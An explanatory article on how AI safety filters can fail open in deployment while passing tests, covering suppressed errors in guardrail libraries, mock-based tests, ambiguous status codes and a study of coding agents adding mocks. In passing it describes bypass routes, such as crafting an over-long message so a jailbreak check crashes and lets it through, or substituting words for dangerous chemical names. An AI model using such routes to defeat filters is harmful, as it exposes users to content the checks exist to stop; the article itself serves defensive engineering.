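# Why AI safety filters can behave differently in tests than in deployment

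## What is a safety filter, and what path does a request take through it?

A safety filter, or guardrail, is software outside an AI model that checks the model's inputs or outputs against a policy and can block content that breaks it. Companies put filters around chatbots, coding assistants and other products built on language models to stop content such as instructions for making weapons, encouragement of self-harm or leaks of personal data. Developers test a filter with an automated program that sends it sample content and counts how often it reacts correctly. That program may run the filter under conditions that users never meet. For example, it may wait longer for an answer than the product does, or ignore an error that would have let a harmful reply through in the product. The test score then differs from the protection users get, even though the filter's ability to recognise harmful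 text hasn't changed.

Many filters are classifiers, machine-learning models that sort text into categories. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the filter on Azure OpenAI, the company's cloud service for OpenAI's models. Its main classifiers cover four categories (hate, sexual content, violence, and self-harm) and rate the text in each as one of four severity levels, from safe to high.

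A filter is usually one layer among several. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model, lists the others: training that teaches the model to answer safely, classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes, a scan of certain conversations that blocks unsafe output in real time, and automated systems that look for patterns across many conversations. So when a chatbot turns down a request, the model may have refused by itself, even if the filter was absent or broken.

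### One request, step by step

When a customer types a question into a company's support chatbot, the company's application builds a request from the question, its standing instructions to the model, the earlier conversation and perhaps some documents. It sends this text, or part of it, to an input check. If the check finds nothing wrong, the model writes a reply, an output check examines the reply, and the application shows it to the customer. The runtime path is the sequence of code, services and settings that the request passes through. It includes network connections, passwords, time limits and error-handling code as well as the classifiers.

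Products arrange these steps differently. OpenAI's *Quickstart*, the introductory guide to its Guardrails library, describes a preflight check that runs before the model call, an input check that runs in parallel with the call, and an output check on the generated text. Running the input check in parallel saves time, but the model starts working before the check finishes. Developers can choose which of these checks to use. The custom guardrails described in *Moderation & Guardrailing*, a guide from the French AI company Mistral, check only input, so they can't catch a harmful reply to an innocent-looking question.

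Filters also differ in how much text they inspect. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, checks everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

Output checks are also difficult because most chatbots display a reply while the model is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's approach, an "exchange classifier" that first assesses the prompt, then examines the reply in small batches as the model produces them, each time together with the prompt. Anthropic included the prompt because attackers had told models to swap the names of dangerous chemicals for harmless words, and a classifier that checked only the reply could miss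 the substitution.

The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the pair of classifiers it replaced, so the researchers put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it. This first classifier sends any exchange it flags to the more accurate one instead of refusing it. In one version, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. Two requests to the same product can therefore take different paths, and a test prompt that the first stage clears does not test the second.

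### Verdict and enforcement

The verdict is the filter's judgement that content breaks the policy, and enforcement is the separate step that acts on it. In Mistral's guide, the classifier gives each category a score between 0 and 1, the software compares each score with a threshold and marks any violations, and an action follows. In the guide's example, both thresholds are 0.1, so a message that scores 0.3 for sexual content and 0.05 for self-harm is marked as a violation only for sexual content.

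Developers choose where to set the threshold. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set its cybersecurity classifiers to catch many requests that were probably harmless. It accepted that this would frustrate some users so that the classifiers would miss fewer harmful requests.

Mistral also sells a moderation service that returns scores but doesn't block anything. Developers have to write the code that acts on those scores, and a mistake in that code can let harmful content through even if the filter classifies everything correctly.

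Even within one company, the same filter verdict can lead to different actions. In Anthropic's apps, a request that the filter flags on a Fable model usually goes to a less capable Claude model by default. Developers who use the API, the interface for outside programs, get a refusal until they configure that switch themselves. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar difference. When a monitor pauses a task, people using ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review the action, while a task running through the API stops. For voice conversations, OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) also lists interruptions, spoken safety messages and ending the call as possible actions.

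The application also has to recognise a block. Web services attach a status code to each response, 200 for success and a number in the 400s for a rejected request. Microsoft and Mistral report a blocked prompt as an error. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* describes a block that arrives as a successful response with a label inside it.

| Service and what it blocked | What the application receives |
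|---|---|
| Microsoft, prompt | Error 400 |
| Microsoft, reply | Response 200, with the finish reason "content_filter" |
| Mistral, prompt | Error 403, with the scores and thresholds |
| Anthropic, prompt or reply | Response 200, with the stop reason "refusal" |

An application will misread the first and third rows if it treats every error as a glitch, and the other two if it treats every 200 as a success. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that an error 400 can also mean the input failed a validation check, and that a refusal by the model itself comes as plain text with no label. Anthropic's classifiers can also stop a reply halfway, and the company tells developers to discard the partial text. If the application has already displayed that text, the user may have read it.

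### Four ways a check can end

A check can end with the filter allowing the content or blocking it. It can also end in an error, because the connection dropped, a password expired or the filter's answer came back garbled. Or it can time out, which means the filter didn't answer within the longest time the application will wait. After an error or a timeout, the user is still waiting and the application has no verdict. If the developer hasn't decided in advance what the application should do then, it follows the default of whatever software the developer is using.

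A filter fails open if it lets content through when it cannot complete its check, and fails closed if it blocks the content instead. A skipped check is a request that passes without the filter having completed its work.

These failures occur in live services. On 27 October 2026, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare announced that its filter for AI applications was having intermittent failures in detecting unsafe topics (*Issues with AI Security for Apps*, 2026). Cloudflare did not state in its first notices whether the affected requests went through.

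The argument for failing closed is that a miss can do far more harm than a false alarm. *PolicyGuard* (2026) presents a filter that keeps coding assistants from sending out confidential data. The filter blocks on timeouts, network errors, unreadable answers and unrecognised verdicts. The paper's reasoning is that a leak is irreversible, whereas a needless block only inconveniences a developer. Failing closed also stops an attacker from getting past a check by disabling it, according to the security advice for Kubernetes (2022), a widely used system for running software on groups of machines.

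According to the same advice, failing closed can disrupt operation. In an invented example, a service gets a million requests a day, one in a thousand of which breaks the policy, and its filter fails to answer 0.1% of the time. On an average day, 1,000 checks fail. If the service fails open, about one harmful request goes unchecked, and the model may still refuse it. If the service fails closed, it refuses about 999 harmless requests. That is a high rate by the standards of the field. Cunningham and colleagues report that their best system refuses 0.05% of live traffic, and they write that an earlier version's rate of 0.38% limited its practical use. Failing closed at a 0.1% failure rate would triple the better system's refusals. These estimates assume that failures happen at random, so they don't hold if an attacker can cause failures at will.

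Whether a filter should fail open or closed depends on what it guards, and many designs fall somewhere in between. Kubernetes suggests failing closed for critical controls and open for lesser ones. Open Policy Agent's *Failing Closed* describes Gatekeeper, a policy checker for Kubernetes that fails open by default and relies on a later audit to find any violations it let through. This is reasonable for a bad setting that an administrator can remove afterwards, but much less so for a chatbot's reply, which nobody can take back once a user has read it.

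Blocking every command to a robot could be dangerous, so *AuthGuard-R* (2026) rejects ordinary commands when its checker fails but keeps a few emergency actions available, such as stopping all motion. *KinyaMed* (2026), a medical triage system for speakers of Kinyarwanda, hands the case to staff when its model is missing or too slow. An earlier build used keyword matching when the model was missing. The developers report that keyword matching sent most critical cases to the routine queue with a confident message, though they can no longer reproduce the exact rates. They have since removed it.

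### What an evaluation harness does

An evaluation harness is a program that feeds test cases to a system, collects the results and computes the scores. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* adds that the harness runs many cases at once and records every step. To test a filter, the tester prepares content that breaks the policy and content that doesn't, and the harness compares the filter's verdict on each item with the right answer. One common score is the catch rate, the share of policy-breaking content that the filter flags when it runs.

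A test harness may leave out the filter. OpenAI reported that it ran its main content and jailbreak tests of GPT-5.6 without the production safeguards, to measure the model's own behaviour. In one test of its later model Astra, it kept the safeguards in "observation-only mode", which, as the name suggests, leaves out enforcement. Such tests are a fair way to study the model, but they give no evidence that the filter would have stopped anything.

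Testers want a harness to be fast because they run it constantly. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* describes a small local suite that finishes in under five seconds and complements larger end-to-end tests. Testers also want the same result each time. Anthropic recommends that a regression suite, which checks that old abilities still work, should pass at nearly 100%, so that any drop means something has broken. But an unreliable connection to a live filter can cause failures even when the new code has no fault. If each call fails 0.1% of the time, a run of 1,000 calls has a 63% chance of at least one failure. A filter built on a language model also uses computing time on every call, which adds up because testers often repeat each case several times.

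Test harnesses can also change what happens after a verdict. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's harness, relabels a refusal by Anthropic's classifiers as "content_filter". Testers can also set it to retry the refused request automatically on another Claude model, as UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains. A tester who reads only the final answer could then miss the original refusal.

Testers change the runtime path to make tests faster, more repeatable and cheaper. They suppress exceptions, so the test harness catches a software error and continues as if the step had succeeded. They replace the filtering service with a mock, which returns answers written in advance. They also allow longer timeouts and send simpler inputs than the product assembles.

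Such changes can produce skew, a systematic difference between the filter's behaviour in tests and in deployment, even if the model behind the filter behaves identically in both. Evaluation awareness is a separate problem, which *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) defines as the model itself responding differently because of cues that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gathers mixed findings on how much this changes behaviour.

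## What happens when the filter itself crashes?

Dropped connections and expired passwords can stop a check before it reaches a verdict. Mend's *Error handling*, a guide to the security company's guardrail library, also lists a bad configuration, a missing software component and an invalid model name.

In Python and many other languages, a step that fails raises an exception, a signal that passes back through the program until some code catches it. If no code catches it, the program stops. Both the product's own code and a test harness can suppress an exception by catching it and letting the program continue. A working filter finds nothing wrong most of the time, so code that continues as if the filter had worked will usually let the content through.

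### Inside OpenAI's Guardrails library

OpenAI's Guardrails library, which OpenAI labels a preview, wraps safety checks around calls to a language model. The library's reference page *Runtime* includes the source code of `run_guardrails`, the function that runs the checks. The function picks out the checks that apply to the type of content, such as plain text, confirms that each has the background information it needs, then runs up to ten at a time. The fields in each check's result include `tripwire_triggered`, which is true if the check found a violation, and `execution_failed`, which is true if the check itself broke.

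Put in simplified form, the function handles each check like this:

```
try:
    result = run the check
except any error:
    write the error to the log
    if raise_guardrail_errors is on:
        pass the error on to the application
    otherwise:
        result = (tripwire_triggered: False, execution_failed: True)
```

The setting `raise_guardrail_errors` is off by default, so a check that crashes returns the same `tripwire_triggered` value as one that finished and found the text harmless. The request goes on unless another check blocks it. The application can tell the two results apart by looking at the `execution_failed` field, but it isn't required to.

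The log contains an error message for each crash. Its closing line gives the total number of results, which includes crashed checks. If an application runs two checks and one crashes, the total is still two.

OpenAI calls this default "Fail-Safe Mode" and the strict alternative "Fail-Secure Mode". The terms are used the same way for electric door locks, where a fail-safe lock opens in a power cut so that people can get out and a fail-secure lock stays shut. A developer who takes "fail-safe" to mean that harmful content stays blocked is wrong, because this mode lets content through when the filter crashes. According to OpenAI, the TypeScript version of the library has the same default under the same name.

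Some errors stop the request even in the default mode. The library raises an exception before any check starts if the configuration file doesn't match the required format or the application hasn't supplied information that a check needs. However, the library suppresses errors in result handlers as well as in checks. Developers can attach a handler that receives every result, for example to alert an engineer when a check fails. If that handler crashes, `run_guardrails` logs the problem and continues, so the engineer may not get the alert.

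When `raise_guardrail_errors` is on, the function passes the error to the application. It also searches the finished results for checks that caught their own errors and set `execution_failed`. If a check catches its own error and returns an ordinary "no violation" result, the function doesn't detect the failure, even with this setting on.

An exception also doesn't block anything by itself. The application has to catch it and refuse the request, and a badly written handler might log the error and send the user's message to the model anyway. Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard*, a security vendor's guide to protecting the tools that AI agents use, warns of a similar problem. It tells developers not to raise an exception from a tool check, because a default error function may swallow it. It recommends returning an explicit rejection instead, which keeps the tool from running.

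The filter can also do nothing without raising an error. If no check matches the type of content, `run_guardrails` returns an empty list. An application that searches the list for violations finds none and proceeds. This could happen if a developer labels a check with the wrong content type, or adds image uploads to a product whose checks cover only text. In a similar case, Pydantic's competing toolkit raises an error the first time an empty chain of guards runs.

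### The switch that test harnesses need

The library has a separate setting for violations. OpenAI's *Tripwires* explains that a violation normally raises an exception, which blocks the request. With `suppress_tripwire=True`, the library returns the violation in the list of results instead, and the application has to read the list and act on it. The two settings work independently:

| `suppress_tripwire` | `raise_guardrail_errors` | A check finds a violation | A check crashes |
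|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off (default) | Exception | Request continues |
| On | Off | Violation listed, request continues | Request continues |
| Off | On | Exception | Exception |
| On | On | Violation listed, request continues | Exception |

Suppressing tripwires makes sense in a harness because the exception carries only one violation, even if several checks found one, and it replaces the full list of results. OpenAI's *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026), a guide that builds an assistant for an investment firm, tests four checks on 21 messages, and every message has a right answer for every check. A request to send a report to someone's email address should set off both the personal-data check and the off-topic check. Under the default setting, the harness would receive only one of those two results.

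A test harness that suppresses tripwires checks whether the filter flags the right content, but not whether the application then blocks it. The harness never runs the line that raises the exception or the application's code for catching it, so the filter can get a perfect score even if either contains a mistake. If a developer copies the setting into the product and forgets to have the code check the filter's results, the filter will block nothing, but its test score will stay the same.

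A log in OpenAI's guide shows that the library's own evaluation tool ran with `suppress_tripwire` on. In one stage of the run, all 16 test messages produced the line that `run_guardrails` writes when it finishes normally, although checks had found violations in several of them. With tripwires on, those violations would have raised exceptions before `run_guardrails` wrote that line.

The other setting is harder to determine because no check failed in that run. The tool's documentation, OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool*, describes no option or output for failed checks, and the scores in the guide have only four categories: harmful content caught, harmful content missed, false alarms and harmless content passed. It is therefore unclear how the tool counts a crash. If it keeps the library's default and reads only `tripwire_triggered`, it would count a crash as a miss on a harmful message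 and as a correct answer on a harmless one.

The same log does show how the tool handled a different gap in its data. The 16 messages had right answers for the jailbreak check, which looks for attempts to talk the model out of its rules. The configuration also included the off-topic check, but the examples shown had no right answers for it. That check flagged seven messages, and the tool gave it zero for both precision (the share of flags that were correct) and recall (the tool's term for the catch rate). Apparently the tool treated each missing answer as "should not be flagged". An automatic tuning program then lowered the check's threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 and then to 0.85, to improve a catch rate that couldn't be measured from the data. OpenAI tells users in its documentation to supply answers for every check, but the program didn't stop when they were missing.

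OpenAI's guide sensibly advises developers to evaluate what they deploy, and it uses one configuration file for both evaluation and deployment. The library's reference page lists `suppress_tripwire` among the options such a file can hold, but in OpenAI's examples, `raise_guardrail_errors` is an argument in the application's code. A test harness and a product can therefore share a file and still treat a crash differently.

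### A misspelled model name

Suppose the investment firm sets up its assistant as OpenAI's guide describes. The jailbreak check sends each message to a small language model, `gpt-4.1-mini`, and flags any message the model rates as an attack with at least 70% confidence. During an update, a developer mistypes the model's name as `gpt-4.1-mimi`. This example is invented, but OpenAI's documentation gives an invalid model name as an example of why a check might fail to execute.

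The team then runs its tests:

1. One test loads the configuration file. It passes, since the name is still a piece of text in the right place.
2. A unit test, which examines one small part of the program in isolation, covers the decision rule. It supplies a ready-made answer with 90% confidence and confirms that the check flags the message. It passes because it never contacts the model, so the name doesn't matter.
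3. Another test sends a harmless question through the whole system and expects a reply. The jailbreak check crashes, the library suppresses the error, and the reply arrives. The test would have passed with a working check too.
4. A last test sends an attack and expects a block. It can pass as well, if a different check blocks the message.

Something close to the fourth result appears in OpenAI's guide. One demonstration sends the assistant a question about its system prompts, which the guide labels a prompt injection (an attempt to override the assistant's instructions). The application blocks the question, but the check named in the output is the off-topic check. A tester who looked only for a block would not learn whether the jailbreak check was working.

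After the update, a user disguises an attack as a question about an investment. The off-topic check classifies it as relevant. The jailbreak check requests a model that doesn't exist, receives an error and crashes. `run_guardrails` logs the error, returns `tripwire_triggered=False` and lets the request continue. The main model may still refuse. If it doesn't, and the output check finds no personal data in the reply, the user gets an answer that the jailbreak check was meant to prevent.

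A fairly ordinary test would have found this mistake. The guide's 21 messages include eight jailbreak attempts, and its published run caught all eight. If the team had run the real check on those messages and scored it by its verdicts, the catch rate would have been zero. With `raise_guardrail_errors` on, the first request of any kind would have produced an error. A permanent crash is easy to see when a test runs the real check on content it should flag, but all four of the firm's tests either left out the real check or accepted a result that didn't depend on it.

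### What other libraries do by default

Mend's library has nearly the same code as OpenAI's and the same default. If a check crashes, the request continues and the library sets `execution_failed`, which the application can check. Unlike OpenAI's library, Mend's also suppresses the exception for a violation by default and returns the violation as a result. With Mend's default settings, the application therefore has to read the results to detect either a crash or a violation, and has to act on the violation itself.

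Guardrails AI, a separate project with a similar name, calls its checks validators and lets developers choose what happens when one of them rejects a text. The default action is `noop`, short for "no operation". In an example from Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions*, a validator checks for personal data in a sentence that contains a name and an email address. It correctly reports that validation failed, but the sentence comes out unchanged. This default suits a developer who wants to log violations before blocking any, but for the user the result is the same as if the validator had crashed and failed open.

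LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests from an application to many model providers. Its guide *OpenAI Moderation* describes a check that sends text to OpenAI's moderation service and rejects violations with a 400 error. The troubleshooting advice mentions invalid passwords for the service, request limits and network problems. It doesn't state whether a request goes through or gets rejected when one of these problems occurs, so a developer would need to find out before relying on the check.

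A check can also receive an answer it can't interpret. Many filters ask a language model for a verdict such as "yes" or "no", and the model may reply with a paragraph. NeMo Guardrails is a library from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Its reference page *nemoguardrails.eval.eval* lists the functions that run an evaluation but doesn't give the rule for a verdict the software can't parse, so it is unclear whether the library counts such an answer as safe, unsafe or an error.

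Arcjet lets the developer choose what happens when a check can't finish, through a setting named `on_guard_error`. If the developer sets it to "deny", the tool doesn't run, just as if the check had found a violation.

### How often error handling causes serious failures

Nobody appears to have counted how often suppressed errors disable AI safety filters. The closest systematic evidence comes from older software. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied five widely used systems that store or process data across many computers: Cassandra, HBase, the Hadoop Distributed File System, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. They randomly sampled 198 severe failures that users had reported, read the discussions, logs and code for each, and reproduced 73.

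Of the 198 failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access or their data. The researchers traced 92% of these to faulty handling of non-fatal errors. The system had detected a problem and signalled it correctly, but the code that received the signal responded incorrectly. Faulty error handling played a part in only 25% of the less serious failures.

Many of the mistakes were simple. In 25% of the catastrophic failures, the code ignored the error or only logged it. In one case, HBase was splitting a large table in two when the file system returned an error. HBase had already removed the record of the old table but hadn't yet created the new ones. The error handler only logged the error, so the data was lost. The developers fixed the bug by making the handler try again.

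Yuan and colleagues concluded that simple testing of the error-handling code could have revealed the fault in 58% of the catastrophic failures, or about 28 of the 48. Some of these faults were ignored errors and other basic mistakes, which a code review or an automatic scan could find. Others would have shown up the first time any test ran the faulty lines. The remaining error-handling faults were more complicated, because the developers hadn't foreseen the situation.

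These systems had been through serious testing, including with tools that inject random errors. The researchers suggest starting instead from the code that handles an error and writing a test that reaches it. Testing `run_guardrails` this way would require only a fake check that always crashes and a decision about what the application should do next.

The study's percentages don't carry over to AI filters. The sample covers data systems, HBase alone accounts for 21 of the 48 catastrophic failures, and with so few cases the 58% has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points. The study also started from failures, so it couldn't count the errors that software handled correctly. Failures are probably harder to notice in filters than in databases. Users complain when a database loses their data, but when a filter fails open they get a normal-looking reply, and someone who wanted a harmful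 answer has no reason to report it.

OpenAI's handler logs the error and marks the result as failed, which is more than the worst code in the study does. If the application never reads that mark, the practical effect is the same as if the handler had only logged the error.

Stopping at every error can also cause serious failures. In 8% of the catastrophic failures in the study, the code shut down a whole system over a problem that it should have survived. In the Hadoop file system, developers meant to shut down a storage machine if its software version was wrong. But their handler caught every kind of error, so a brief glitch in the central server brought down every storage machine in the cluster. A filter that fails closed on any error could take a product offline in much the same way.

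### When failing open is reasonable

Failing closed causes more needless refusals as a product adds checks. In the setup from OpenAI's guide, three checks depend on a remote service: moderation, jailbreak and off-topic. If each fails independently 0.1% of the time and any failure blocks the request, errors alone block 1 − 0.999³, or about 0.3%, of all requests.

The checks also differ in importance. The off-topic check keeps the firm's assistant from answering questions about subjects such as pizza. If that check crashes, refusing to tell an investor how a fund has performed would be worse than risking an off-topic answer. The other checks still run when one fails open.

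This argument depends on failures being rare and scattered, but a misspelled model name disables a check on every request until somebody corrects it. The firm's assistant failed open, so customers saw normal service. If it had failed closed, it would have stopped working for everyone, and the team would have heard about it within minutes.

Checks can also fail together. The jailbreak and off-topic checks in the guide use the same small model, while the assistant runs on a different one, GPT-5.2. If the small model became unavailable, both checks would stop working and the assistant would keep answering without them. The calculation that assumes independent failures doesn't cover this case.

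An attacker may also be able to cause the crash. `run_guardrails` suppresses errors caused by the text itself, just as it suppresses network faults. If a message is too long for the model behind the jailbreak check but not for the main model, the check fails and the message goes through. An attacker who discovers this can bypass the check this way every time.

Failing open is easier to defend if the team can see when it happens. *Monitor guardrail decisions*, documentation from the software-testing company BrowserStack, describes a record that separates checks that passed from checks that "failed open", meaning that the software couldn't evaluate the rule and the call went ahead. A team with this record can count its skipped checks and set an alarm, but a team that stores only whether each request was blocked can't later tell a skipped check from a passed one.

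Developers may want the off-topic check to fail open and the jailbreak check to fail closed. OpenAI's `raise_guardrail_errors` doesn't allow that directly, because it applies to every check in the call. Developers can instead leave it off, look for `execution_failed` in each result before showing the reply, and refuse the request if the jailbreak check crashed. Because that rule is in the application's own code, a harness that calls only the library won't test it.

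## What does a test miss when it replaces the filtering service with a mock?

One of the investment firm's tests supplied a ready-made answer instead of contacting the model, so it passed despite the misspelled name. A stand-in like this is called a test double. *Test Doubles*, Trenk and Bly's chapter on how Google tests its software, compares it to an actor's stunt double. Many developers call every test double a "mock", although the word also has a narrower meaning.

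### Kinds of test double

The usual classification, from a book on software testing (Meszaros, 2007), has five kinds of stand-in. A dummy only fills a gap in the code. A stub returns answers that the tester has chosen in advance. Meszaros calls it a Responder if it returns valid answers and a Saboteur if it returns errors. A spy is a stub that also records what the tested code sends to it. A mock, in the narrow sense, compares the calls it receives with the ones the tester expects and fails the test if they differ. A fake is a simplified but working version of the real component, such as a database that keeps its records in memory.

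Testers can also save a response from the real service and replay it later. The saved response would count as a stub, but its format is realistic because the real service produced it.

For a safety filter, a passing test means something different with each double:

| Test double | Example | What a passing test can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stub | Always answers "violation" | The application blocks when it receives that answer | Whether the filter would flag the message |
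| Spy or mock | Records every call to the filter | The application sent the right text at the right moment | Whether the filter would return a usable answer |
| Fake | Flags messages that contain words from a short list | The application copes with a mixture of allowed and blocked messages | The real filter's catch rate |
| Recorded response | Replays an answer saved last March | The application can read the format the service used in March | Whether the format has changed, or what the service returns in situations nobody recorded |

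Trenk and Bly are wary of tests that only examine calls. In their example, a test replaces a program's number-sorting routine with a mock. The test can confirm that the program called the routine, but not that the numbers ended up in order. They recommend such tests when the number or order of calls matters, as it often does for a filter. For example, an output check that runs after the customer has read the reply is useless, and a spy can detect that mistake.

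Fidelity is how closely a test double behaves like the component it replaces. According to Trenk and Bly, a fake needs perfect fidelity only from the perspective of the test. For example, if a real file system raises an error when a file is missing, the fake one has to raise it too. But a fake doesn't normally reproduce the real component's delays, so it can't show what happens when a filter is slow.

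They also allow a fake to leave out rare errors that most tests don't need, as long as it raises an error when a test reaches the missing part. This is sensible for most software, but a safety filter's rare errors determine whether it fails open, so a safety test needs a fake that reproduces them.

### An error that looks like a success

In this invented example, an application asks a remote filter whether it may show a reply to the user:

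```python
def may_show(reply):
    response = filter_service.check(reply)
    if response.status != 200:
        return False
    verdict = response.body["violence"]
    return not verdict.get("filtered", False)
```

The developer wants the application to fail closed, so the function withholds the reply if the status is anything other than 200. The last line looks up the field `filtered` in the verdict. If the field is missing, Python uses the `False` inside the brackets.

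The developer then writes a test with a stub:

```python
def test_blocks_violent_reply():
    answer = Response(200, {"violence": {"filtered": True}})
    filter_service.check = Mock(return_value=answer)
    assert may_show("any text") == False
```

The stub returns the same verdict whatever the text is, so the test would pass even if the text were harmless. In another test, the stub returns `filtered: False`, and the function allows the reply. In a third, it returns status 500, a server error, and the function blocks the reply. All three tests pass, and together they run every line of the function, so a test coverage tool would report 100%.

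In deployment, the classifier behind the filter breaks down on one reply. The web server in front of it is working, so the application receives status 200 with this body:

```
{"violence": {"error": {"code": "classifier_failed"}}}
```

Microsoft documents a similar error object for Azure OpenAI. The function receives status 200 and continues. The verdict has no `filtered` field, so Python uses `False`, and `not False` is `True`. The application therefore shows the reply even though the check wasn't completed. Nothing raises an exception, so setting the application to stop at every exception wouldn't help, and the log may contain nothing unusual.

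A safer last line is `return verdict.get("filtered") is False`, which allows the reply only if the service has explicitly cleared it. The developer could also write `verdict["filtered"]`, which raises an exception if the field is missing. But if the surrounding library suppresses exceptions, as OpenAI's does by default, the reply would still go out.

The tests missed the error because the developer wrote the function and the stubs with the same mistaken idea of what the service returns. Trenk and Bly identify this as a general weakness of stubs, which duplicate details of how the real component behaves with no guarantee that the details are right. Tests that use these stubs would never reveal the error, however often they ran. If the real service returned an error object in one check out of 2,000, a team that sent it 3,000 violent replies would have a 78% chance of seeing at least one get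 through this way.

Some mocking tools can hide even a misspelled field name. `MagicMock`, a common Python tool, supplies a placeholder for anything the tester hasn't specified, and Python treats that placeholder as true. If a tester sets the status to 200 but forgets the response body, a test that expects a block will pass even if the code reads a misspelled field such as `filterd`.

Trenk and Bly recommend contract tests, which run the same checks against the mock and the real component. A contract test would reveal that the service had renamed `filtered`. It would probably miss the error object, because that object appears only when the classifier fails, and customers usually can't make a vendor's classifier fail on demand.

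A stub can return that error object every time. Trenk and Bly count this among the main advantages of stubs, since a tester may be unable to trigger some errors in the real component. In Meszaros's terms, the developer had written two Responders and a Saboteur that returned the wrong kind of error. One more stub that returned status 200 with an error object would have made the original function fail its test. A stub scripted to fail is therefore the best tool for testing this fault, but someone first has to know that the service can respond this way.

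Other parts of AI services also have failures that look like successes. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes five failures in gateways, the software that passes requests to AI providers. Two of the five returned status 200 and passed every standard health check. In one of these, two requests from the same conversation arrived together and one's record overwrote the other's, so part of the conversation disappeared. The researchers noticed only because the model kept to its assigned persona less consistently in a benchmark they were running. None of the five cases involved a safety filter, and five cases are too few to show how common such failures are. But Pandey and Singh also point out that developers test controls such as rate limits while everything is working, yet need them most when the provider is having problems.

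### What developers mock, and how mocks age

A filter that runs as an online service is the kind of component that developers mock most. *Mock objects for testing java systems* (Spadini, Aniche and colleagues, 2018) examines four Java systems, in which about 25% of the 4,419 test units contained at least one mock. In a sample of 2,178 components that the tests depended on, developers mocked web services and databases most often. In a survey of 105 developers, about 82% said that they always or almost always mock web services. These figures may be higher than for developers in general, because the researchers chose systems that routinely use mocks and recruited respondents through Twitter, mailing lists and their own contacts.

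Developers replace live services with stubs to make tests faster, cheaper and more reliable, so a team can run hundreds of them after every change. One interviewee's database tests took 40 minutes to run without a stub. Trenk and Bly give the example of a payment system, where every test with the real credit card service would incur transaction fees.

The interviewees knew that mocks made their tests less realistic. They mocked database code when testing other components, but they also wrote separate tests that ran that code against a real database. A team could do the same with a filter by mocking it in everyday tests and writing a smaller set of tests that call the live service. Without the live tests, the everyday ones can all pass even though the team has never tested the connection between the application and the filter.

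Developers also tend to keep mocks once they add them. Of the test classes that used mocks, 83% had them from the first version, and developers later removed them from only 13%. In most of the 20 removals the researchers inspected, developers had switched to the real component.

The mocks changed often. Spadini and colleagues examined 336 changes to mocks by hand and found that changes in the real code had forced 51% of them, for example when a developer renamed a method or added a parameter. Developers told the researchers that one of the main difficulties with mocks was keeping them consistent with the real components.

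The problem is worse with a remote filter. If a Java developer renames a method, a test that still mocks the old name won't compile, so the developer has to fix it. But if an outside company changes the format of its filter's responses, the customer's stub keeps returning the old format and the tests keep passing.

Google's experience was similar, according to Trenk and Bly. When tools for creating mocks first became available at the company, engineers used them almost everywhere. They took several years to realise that these tests needed constant maintenance and rarely found bugs, and many then returned to more realistic tests. Trenk and Bly give no measurements, so this is an informed account from one company.

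### Do AI coding agents mock too much?

AI coding agents, which can write and run code with little supervision, now write some of these tests. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) analysed about 1.25 million commits (saved sets of changes) made by developers and agents in 2025 across 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. They identified agents' work by looking for agents' names among each commit's authors. Agents wrote or co-wrote 11,035 commits that changed tests, and 36% of these added mocks, compared with 26% of the other 158,326 test commits.

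Projects differ in how much they mock, so Hora and Robbes also compared agents with other authors inside the same project:

| Agent activity in the project | Projects | Agents' test commits that add mocks (median) | Others' test commits that add mocks (median) | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 49 commits | 282 | 27% | 24% | Negligible |
| 50 or more commits | 179 | 36% | 28% | Small |

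The study shows that agents add mocks somewhat more often, but not that they add too many. Hora and Robbes counted a test commit as adding a mock if it introduced a name containing a word such as "mock", "stub" or "fake", and they didn't assess whether the test would have been better without the mock. They also counted commits as non-agent when a developer used an AI tool without crediting it, which could hide part of the difference.

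Agents also seemed to use fewer kinds of test double. They added fakes in 32% of the projects where they used any doubles, while other authors added fakes in 57% of those same projects. Part of this gap is expected, because other authors usually made more test commits per project and so had more chances to add a fake.

Agents made the most mock-adding commits in promptfoo, a tool for testing applications built on language models, where 148 of their 232 test commits added mocks. The high count doesn't mean that promptfoo's tests are poor, since a testing tool has to work with many outside services and its developers can't call them all after every change.

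The browser-use project's written rules tell its agents never to mock anything except the language model. If a project with such a rule uses a language model as its safety filter, an agent could reasonably read the rule as permission to mock the filter.

### Ariane 5: a simulated unit in the system test

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded after about 40 seconds. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to the inertial reference units, which measure the rocket's orientation and movement. The active unit and its backup ran the same software, which engineers had reused almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

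One part of the software, which served no purpose after lift-off, converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, a format that can't hold values above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, so the number went over the limit. The conversion raised an exception, and the backup unit shut down, as its specification required for any exception. The active unit failed in the same way about 0.05 seconds later.

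The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which processed it as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred, and the resulting forces tore the rocket apart. `may_show` has a similar fault, because it continues after an error report as if it had received a valid verdict.

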